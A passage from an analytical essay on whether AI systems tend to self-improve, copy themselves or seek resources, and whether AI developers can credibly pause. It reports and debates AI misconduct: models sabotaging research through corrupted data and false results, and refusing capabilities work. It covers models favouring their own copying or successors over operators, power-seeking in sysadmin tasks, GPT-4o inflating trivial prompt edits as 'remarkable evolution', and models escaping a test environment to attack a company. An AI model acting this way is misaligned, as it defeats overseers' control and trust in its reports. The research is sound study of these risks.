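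Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that only an AI that specialises in gaining power can make it more powerful. If switched on, this specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use every resource to gain more power, so the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. It does better to leave the specialist off and make a few. In terms of the threshold example, q is zero.

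The paperclip AI would still switch on an AI that specialises in research. A research AI can't seize resources, and it would refuse to create a power-seeking AI for the same reason the paperclip AI did. Gans therefore expects an AI to become better at its job without becoming more powerful, whereas Salib expects it to avoid any major improvement it can't align.

Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could get the specialist to hand over its gains just by instructing it to, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and would keep gathering power in case it needed more. He takes more seriously the possibility that a single AI could gain power while keeping its original goals. He can't rule this out, and if such an AI is possible, the danger returns.

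Salib calls the assumptions highly debatable and tries to avoid relying on them. Research and power seem especially hard to separate. A research AI that became very good at finding software flaws or persuading people would gain power, whether or not anyone designed it to.

### Improvements that need little trust

The most common objection to Salib is that a system can become more capable without changing anything that affects its goals. Running on faster hardware is the clearest example. Salib concedes that this would be fairly low-risk, but replies that it might involve building a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a mind running many times faster might develop new priorities. The factory argument applies less to a system that can rent chips or break into a data centre.

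A system could also make exact copies of itself. If three copies each have a 0.6 chance of success and fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability 0.94, which is better than the improved system in the threshold example and requires no new training. But identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, and if they always fail together, the chance stays at 0.6. Salib adds that copies with self-regarding goals would compete, and that large groups often drift away from what their members want. A system could limit that danger by giving its copies short tasks and deleting them afterwards.

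A system could also improve in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level systems might first build a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. If ten steps take a system from 0.6 to 0.9, and each has a 97 percent chance of preserving its goals, the goals survive all ten with probability 0.74. That makes the steps worthwhile if a successor with other goals would do no harm, but not if it would do the system harm of 0.5. At 99 percent a step, the probability is 0.90, and the steps are worthwhile in both cases. Checking each successor would help, but errors too small to notice can add up, as with the agents that Tětek and colleagues studied.

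A commenter on David Manheim's post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* expects an AI as good as a top human researcher to find many improvements of this kind, such as choosing better material to learn from. Unlike human researchers, it could run and study the process that made it. The commenter accepts that careful improvement would be slower than reckless improvement, but thinks a lead of a few months would make up for the difference.

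Some goals may also be easier to preserve than others. A system whose goal fits into a short formula can check a successor for it more easily than a system with hundreds of competing, human-like values can. Suppose the first system estimates q at 0.95 and the second at 0.7. In the example with the harmful successor, the first would go ahead and the second would not. Fear of a misaligned successor would then restrain the systems with the most human-like values but not the single-minded ones. Salib could answer that trained systems don't store any goal as a formula. That answer would fail if a system learned to build successors with a more readable design, which If Anyone Builds It regards as possible.

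### When the developer gives the order

Manheim argues that AI systems should refuse to work on making AI more capable. He says a model that does this work isn't improving itself, since the company will discard it once the replacement is ready. Some people who played the role of AI systems in strategy games reached the same conclusion. In one exercise described under Manheim's post, the players running misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligences because they didn't think they could control them. In another, an American AI refused to improve capabilities until people it trusted took charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. The players were people guessing how an AI would reason, so the games are weaker evidence that a trained model would act on the argument than that the argument is easy to grasp.

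An AI that refuses to improve itself may achieve little if other systems carry on. Another commenter notes that an AI could reason as developers do and conclude that some other company's AI will build the successor anyway. Salib is more hopeful that AI systems could reach an agreement, because they might show one another their code, or predict one another because they are copies, and there may be only a few of them at first.

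However, developers have their own reasons to automate research, and they don't need the system's consent. Manheim concedes that a company whose model refuses can punish the refusal or keep trying until it gets a model that complies. A system that foresaw this would do better to pretend to cooperate. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead nowhere, and he presents this as a way to save people from building something worse. To a developer, this would look like any other sabotage. The developer could respond by checking the work closely enough to notice if the model did it badly, and would then get a successor whatever the model preferred.

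## What current systems do, and which systems competition favours

In theory, a goal-seeking system will make itself more capable once it can. Researchers can now give models real or apparent means to change or copy themselves, and record what they choose.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had six models rewrite their own system prompts, or standing instructions, in the following loop.

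1. The model reads its current system prompt, which is empty at the start.
2. It drafts a new one.
3. It tests the draft in conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft.
4. It writes down what it found.
5. It adopts the draft as the next version, throws it away, or declares that it has finished.

After adopting a version, the model leaves a note for the next round and the loop repeats, normally for up to 20 versions. Each run used one of three instructions. In "freedom" runs, the model was given no goal and could do whatever it liked with the tools. In "happiness" runs, it was told to create a happier version of itself, and in "improvement" runs, a better one, deciding for itself what "better" meant. All three instructions said that stopping was acceptable. Each model ran three times under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

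| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Average number of versions | Drafts it rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 2.8 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 3.0 | 68% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 12.6 | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 13.7 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 17.7 | 44% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 18.0 | 4% | 2.8 |

How often models chose to stop also depended on the instruction. They did so in 15 of the 18 freedom runs, but in only 9 of the happiness runs and 7 of the improvement runs. Grok-4 stopped in every freedom and happiness run, but never when told to improve itself. Some of what looks like a drive to self-improve is therefore just models following an instruction to do so.

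Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue past the limit to see whether it would ever stop, and it reached version 101 without stopping. The prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, while about 30 percent of its distinct words were new at each step. Version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49 but different adjectives, with "Unbounded" replacing "Enhanced" and "Pioneering" replacing "Innovative". In its note, GPT-4o described this as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list in one of its versions and described that version as "a genuine step forward".

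Stroganov tested whether such changes affected the models' answers by taking questions from the models' own tests and generating new answers under the old and new prompts. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as no difference. All 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons showed no difference, as did 12 of Grok-4's 20. GPT-5.1 picked the old prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new prompt's in 3. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the new prompt's answer in 7 of 10, mostly because answers produced with its first prompt beat those produced with no prompt. An outside judge might find differences that the models missed, or reject some that they found.

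Continuing in this loop doesn't necessarily show that a model has a drive to expand. The model receives a request for another version each time and has to take a separate action to end the loop. No model could gain computing power, money or new weights by continuing. The study is small, and its newest models date from late 2025. Claude helped write the paper, a conflict of interest that Stroganov discloses, but the logs are public.

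The results are still evidence against the idea that every capable model has a drive to improve itself. The two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, and in 14 of them within three versions. The results are weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, which concerns systems with goals that extend beyond the current task. A chatbot with an empty prompt may have no such goal for self-improvement to serve.

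### What "I" refers to

What has to survive is less clear for a language model than for a person, because a model's "I" could mean its weights, one running process, the whole family of models it belongs to, its goal or its preferences. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained each of five models with public weights to adopt each of these meanings, producing 25 variants. For each meaning, they used short dialogues, 1,200 in all, about what "I" refers to and when it ends, and removed any that expressed or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

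They then asked the models to approve or decline a proposal to copy their entire deployment. The copy would run where an adequate system already existed, and the original would carry on unchanged, so copying served no purpose for the task. In another scenario, the model had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire, with a backup kept. It could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that put the model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that followed the operator. The table gives averages over the five models, and "base" means the models as their developers released them.

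| What "I" refers to | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated system | Successor follows the operator | Successor is its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 15% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Weights | 53% | 29% | 85% | 11% |
| Model family | 42% | 19% | 43% | 48% |
| Goal | 43% | 16% | 46% | 44% |
| Preferences | 45% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| Running process | 24% | 13% | 86% | 10% |

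The 15 percent average for base models is misleading because it comes almost entirely from Google's Gemma, which approved copying itself 69 percent of the time. The other four approved at most 3 percent of the time. Training lowered Gemma's approval rate to between 3 and 12 percent, the opposite of its effect on the other models. Without Gemma, the average rises from under 2 percent for base models to between 49 and 64 percent for the four variants in which more than one system can be the same "I". Part of this increase comes from a greater tolerance of copying in general, since the variants also approved more copies of unrelated systems.

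These models protected whatever they had learned to call "I", but usually accepted the loss of a single copy of it. Those that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of those weights. Yet they approved their own shutdown and deletion 74 percent of the time if an identical deployment took over, compared with 47 percent for the base models.

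Hao and Ho's scenario leaves the decision to the model without specifying what the operator wants, so it doesn't support their claim that choosing a continuation goes against the operator's instruction. The more worrying choice is a successor that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's. Base models never chose it, while the family, goal and preference variants chose it 8, 10 and 17 percent of the time, respectively.

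Base models seem to preserve existing preferences by default, whether those preferences are their own or another system's. When they could choose a successor's preferences, they gave it their own in about 97 percent of answers. That result alone would look like the goal protection that Omohundro predicted, but when asked to configure the successor of an unrelated system, they kept that system's preferences equally often.

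All these answers are stated preferences between options in imaginary situations. No model could actually copy itself or train a successor, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. Even so, the experiment weakens the idea that a tendency to spread comes with having a goal. Most of the base models showed almost no preference for copying themselves, but their variants showed one after a small amount of training that didn't describe copying as desirable. If the effect carries over to real actions, a developer could create or prevent such a tendency through what it tells a model about itself.

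### Resource-seeking in ordinary work

Few experiments directly measure whether models seek resources. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that experiments on "power-seeking" often measure whether a model escapes human control or wins by cheating, for instance by altering the board in a chess game it is losing. A model can do either without gathering resources.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) came closer by giving seven models the job of running a Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, with repeated runs under four sets of conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another model checked for actions that went beyond what the task needed. For example, an agent asked to create an account that can only read logs might also give itself full control of the machine without needing a password.

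After people checked the flagged cases, the corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to 5.6 percent of tasks, depending on the model. Before correction, the average score for acquiring resources, which included hoarding them and collecting unnecessary data, was 0.87 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, and some of that was due to confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started them without being asked, guessing what they required. When the researchers told the same model to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so the judge could at least detect blatant cases.

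People confirmed 40 cases in 2,800 tasks, or 1.4 percent. If every task carried that risk independently, an agent would have a 76 percent chance of at least one case in 100 tasks. But the rate was 1.0 percent when a model finished within 5 turns and 8.7 percent when it needed 16 to 20. Longer tasks may give a model more reason to gather resources, or hard tasks may cause more mistakes.

Azarm and colleagues limited tasks to 25 turns, which they say may be too short for instrumental goals to appear. The theory also predicts this, because an agent that will finish its job in 20 minutes would gain little from a second server. Low rates on short tasks are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it ran a business for a year.

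### Spreading without wanting to

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection to argue that selection pressure will shape AI systems.

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies and users give AI agents different goals, tools and limits.
2. **Inheritance.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers copy models, train new ones on the outputs of old ones, and reuse designs and data.
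3. **Unequal copying.** Some variants leave more copies than others. Customers adopt the agents that work best, and competitors imitate them.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. This kind of selection doesn't require genes. Suppose one AI is easy to switch off, while a company relies on another so heavily in its daily work that switching it off would be expensive. The second will probably last longer and be used as the basis for later systems, even if nobody designed it to resist removal. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour systems that deceive people or accumulate influence whenever doing so makes them more successful.

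Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that this was a string of verbal arguments and asked for an actual model. A very simple one shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose a variant makes up a share p of all deployments and gets copied a fraction s more often than the rest in each cycle. Its share in the next cycle is

$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+ps}$$

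This means that the ratio of the variant to everything else grows by a factor of 1 + s per cycle. To go from 1 percent of deployments to half, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 1. With a 10 percent advantage, this takes

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48 \text{ cycles}$$

In the first cycle the variant's share rises only from 1 to 1.1 percent, too little for anyone to notice. Around the halfway point it gains more than two percentage points a cycle, and 48 cycles later it has 99 percent. The variant reaches half in seven weeks if a cycle is a day, or in eight years if a cycle is a new model release every two months.

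If developers also withdraw a fraction d of the variant's copies in each cycle, the ratio changes by a factor of (1 + s)(1 − d) instead, so the variant declines when d is greater than s/(1 + s).

| Copying advantage per cycle | Cycles from 1% to half, with no removal | Copies that developers must withdraw each cycle to stop the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 48 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 11 | 33% |
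| 100% | 7 | 50% |

A small advantage is easy to cancel, provided that developers can recognise the variant. If they can't, even a small advantage eventually wins.

The arithmetic holds however the variant gets copied more, and the most obvious way is to be a better product. A model that never tries to get itself copied can become the most copied model in the world because customers like it. Selection therefore explains how systems spread much more easily than it explains why they would seek to spread. To explain the seeking, resource-seeking has to be what gets a system copied, and Hendrycks accepts that it sometimes has the opposite effect. An agent that hoards its resources can lose to one that gives some up to create helpers, and an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly among competitors with more sensible goals.

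### Breeders under pressure

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people decide which AI systems get copied. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but compares it to domestication, where intelligent breeders can select for traits such as docility and obedience. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as control over reproduction and concludes that AI systems are still domesticated. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Breeders can also select for aggression, as they did with pit bulls.

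Hendrycks replies that competing breeders aren't free to choose. A developer that selects for caution may lose customers to one that selects for results, so what people choose is mostly "a function of competition". He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He adds that people may discover a harmful trait only after they already depend on the system that has it.

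Competition forces developers to select for what buyers will pay for, which doesn't have to mean selfish systems. Few buyers want an agent that runs up their computing bill or gives itself extra permissions, so competition should remove such an agent about as reliably as it removes a slow one. The danger lies in traits that buyers can't see or that harm someone else. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agents not to break the law and another telling them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and may earn more, and the people they harm have no say in which agents the company buys.

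Controlling every step of selection doesn't guarantee the right result either. The Darwin Gödel Machine's builders chose its scoring rules, but some agents still cheated, because selection favours whatever the rules measure. GPT-4o's 101 prompts suggest a commercial version of this problem. A developer that charges by usage earns more from an agent that keeps revising its work than from one that stops. Customers who compare the versions will switch to something cheaper, but those who rely on the agent's own report of "remarkable evolution" may keep paying.

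Hendrycks's historical evidence supports his argument that competition can make developers give up a property they would have liked to keep, but it doesn't show that competition favours systems that try to gain power. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand.

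Selection is also slower today than Hendrycks's picture of rapid generations suggests. All copies of a released model have the same weights, so selection among models acts on a limited number of releases that companies have tested and chosen. Selection can act faster on the prompts, memories and tools that users add. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists pressures that could become more important, including the replacement of agents based on how well they perform after release.

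Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if people lost control of copying. *The Selfish Machine* concedes that superintelligent systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies. One of its authors argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this is not about to happen.

People can lose some of that control even if systems never escape. A developer that lets its models choose training data and configure their successors gives them part of the breeder's job. If those models usually keep existing preferences, as Hao and Ho's base models did, a harmful preference could last for many generations unless a person finds and removes it.

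## Whether developers can hold back

People can control which AI systems spread only if developers are able to slow down when something looks wrong. The developers' record of slowing down is also the best test of whether expansion is an "imperative" for them or only an incentive. If a developer has to expand to survive, its voluntary delays should be absent, tiny or fatal to it. If it only has an incentive to expand, it could delay for longer and survive.

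| Pressure to grow | If slowing down costs little | If slowing down costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The developer slows down when it gets something in return, such as a safer model or a better reputation | It carries on unless a law or an agreement also slows its rivals |
| Drive | It carries on, even if slowing down would pay | It carries on |
| Imperative | It slows down briefly | It carries on, or it slows down and fails |

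A short delay that loses a company little is evidence against a drive, but it is consistent with both an incentive and an imperative. Only a delay that causes a large loss, relative to what the company can bear, can distinguish between those two.

### The 2023 letter and the promises that followed

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, and no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that this was clearly because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. But if the labs refused because they saw no use for the extra time, which was Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, their refusal is little evidence about the effect of competition. Amodei now believes that an extra year or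 two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, though he also thinks labs would give up more by pausing now.

Later in 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge had also been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an Anthropic employee who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

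The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list alone, because if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected competitive pressure, before any rival had forced it to choose.

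One commitment to delay remains, in an appendix. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's game, where the leader stops until either safety or its rival catches up.

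A model may soon meet the first condition. To do so, it must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI must have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. METR's October estimate comes close to the second test. The other condition is harder to meet because, according to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a two-month lead would have to delay by at most two months, and Anthropic itself judges how long its lead is.

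*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic has a lead of that length, the clause obliges it to delay, and it loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day. Over two months it would lose $120 billion, or 8 percent of what investors thought the company was worth in November. That would hurt shareholders and staff, but it wouldn't stop the company from paying its bills.

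OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and still protects the public better than the rival does.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI calls a model "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development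 until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. The company also extended its automatic monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the activity it covers. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

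OpenAI kept its place at the frontier despite the pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. A company under a growth imperative could probably have accepted a two-week pause too, so the episode is mainly evidence against an unconditional drive to grow. OpenAI kept a promise it had made in advance, but it also had a commercial reason to stop, since a second attack might have driven away customers or brought in regulators.

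Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists more cynical explanations for the summer's slowdown. The leading companies might want to shut out newcomers or control their spending before going public, or they might have run out of compute. In each case, slowing down would have served the company's interests. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Neither company seems likely to fail as a result. This is good evidence that firms with other large businesses don't have to lead at the frontier, although both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI and so profit from a race in which they only partly compete.

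### Calls for someone else to set the pace

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Amodei followed with a three-step plan in September. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

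1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Their support committed them to little, because under the plan they did not have to act until others did too. Lobbying is better evidence of whether developers are willing to hold back. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Axios quotes, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

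Opinion inside the companies was also divided. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed, saying he believed the company was trying its best. A developer's speed is a poor guide to what its staff want when people with such views keep working there.

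### What Anthropic gave up in November

On November 30, Amodei announced three voluntary measures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him on the first: Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei may extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of research by mid-January (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

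The second measure is an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the third measure, a halt to the general release of new advanced models. Of the three measures, the halt affects sales most directly, but it may not slow research at all, because the compute customers would have used for a new model is left for Anthropic's own researchers.

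Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but the delay is small compared with Anthropic's finances. If the next model would have raised annual revenue of $67.8 billion by a fifth, receiving that extra revenue six weeks late would cost about $1.6 billion, less than 1 percent of the roughly $249 billion the company had after its share offering. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, so Anthropic could afford restraint unusually well. The delay shows that Anthropic can survive losing six weeks, but not that it could survive falling a year behind.

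A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake delay. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

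### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated the effects the next day. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these medians from the group's model.

| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
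| A 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027, for every improvement in models | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low and says all of them are very uncertain. But the contrast between six weeks and two or three days makes sense, because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover before then. The company loses little research progress, so the delay is a weak safety measure and a weak test of whether the company can hold back.

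Amodei proposes the 60 to 90 day wait as a law to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. The law would bar developers from using a much more capable model to improve future models until the wait was over, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

A wait costs less progress than its length suggests because the previous model keeps working. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets research back by

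$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

days. If a new model speeds up research by 20 percent, a 14-day wait costs 2.3 days, and over six generations it costs two weeks. If each model doubles the speed, the total is six weeks. A 75-day wait costs 75 days over six generations in the first case and 225 in the second. The rule therefore slows progress most when AI is accelerating research most, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

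The wait also gives developers a reason to avoid triggering it. A company could release many small upgrades and claim that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every increment, an assumption he calls generous.

### Checking that rivals have slowed down

The Anthropic Institute wrote in a June essay that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Next Web reports that four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. The release was consistent with the offer because no other developer had stopped. But such an offer is of little use until someone can check whether other developers have slowed down or paused.

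According to Felstead, Anthropic thinks a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs happen inside private data centres, and a company could keep improving its methods with smaller experiments while its largest run was paused.

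Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would work inside each company, check that it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and says Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

Karpf rejects the comparison with bank supervision. Banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose severe fines, whereas Anthropic could withdraw an invitation. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs there and well-paid ones to depend on the industry's money. He thinks the result would be closer to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, an energy company that later collapsed in scandal,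 than to bank supervision.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment, which gives his argument some support, though METR's refusal to accept payment weakens the part about money. Anthropic's scaling policy also bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. This rule is sensible, but Anthropic's board can change it.

Amodei's November proposals address Karpf's point about enforcement. Amodei now wants a law that would require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, assess its risks and submit to outside testing. The law would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. This doesn't answer Karpf's broader complaint that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the industry shouldn't design its own supervision. Karpf also thinks the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency,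 could already do much more to hold companies liable for harm.

### Agreeing to slow down without breaking the law

Even if rivals could check on one another, American antitrust law might forbid them to agree to hold back. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

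He uses a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the design. In the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies creates the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Firm commitments, notifications and penalties make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

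Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. A group of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic risks differently, but the companies would still face years of litigation, and triple damages if they lost.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked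 antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Their caution is reasonable, since a general exemption could also shelter ordinary price-fixing. But guidance from federal regulators wouldn't bind the state attorneys general or private plaintiffs who can also sue. For now, a delay that a company chooses alone, like Anthropic's, is legally safer than a joint delay, which would achieve more. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He considers this the least likely solution in the near term, though he wrote in June, before the industry's leaders had asked for such a statute.

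### Rivals abroad

American law can't bind Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is the strictest version of the national argument, because it rules out even a small delay.

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By Lifland's estimates, a 60 to 90 day wait would shorten that lead by 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do most white-collar work. This would leave 7 to 8.5 months of a 12-month lead, but only 1 to 2.5 months of a 6-month lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, partly because it has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter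 controls on chips.

The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would restart research but go only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. The two men disagree more about how long alignment will take, which nobody yet knows, than about China.

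### Self-serving or too weak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Risk assessments and resident evaluators are a bigger burden for a small company than for one worth $1.5 trillion. But a waiting period restricts the developer with the strongest new model and gives followers time to catch up, so it would be odd for a leader to ask for one if it only wanted to protect its position.

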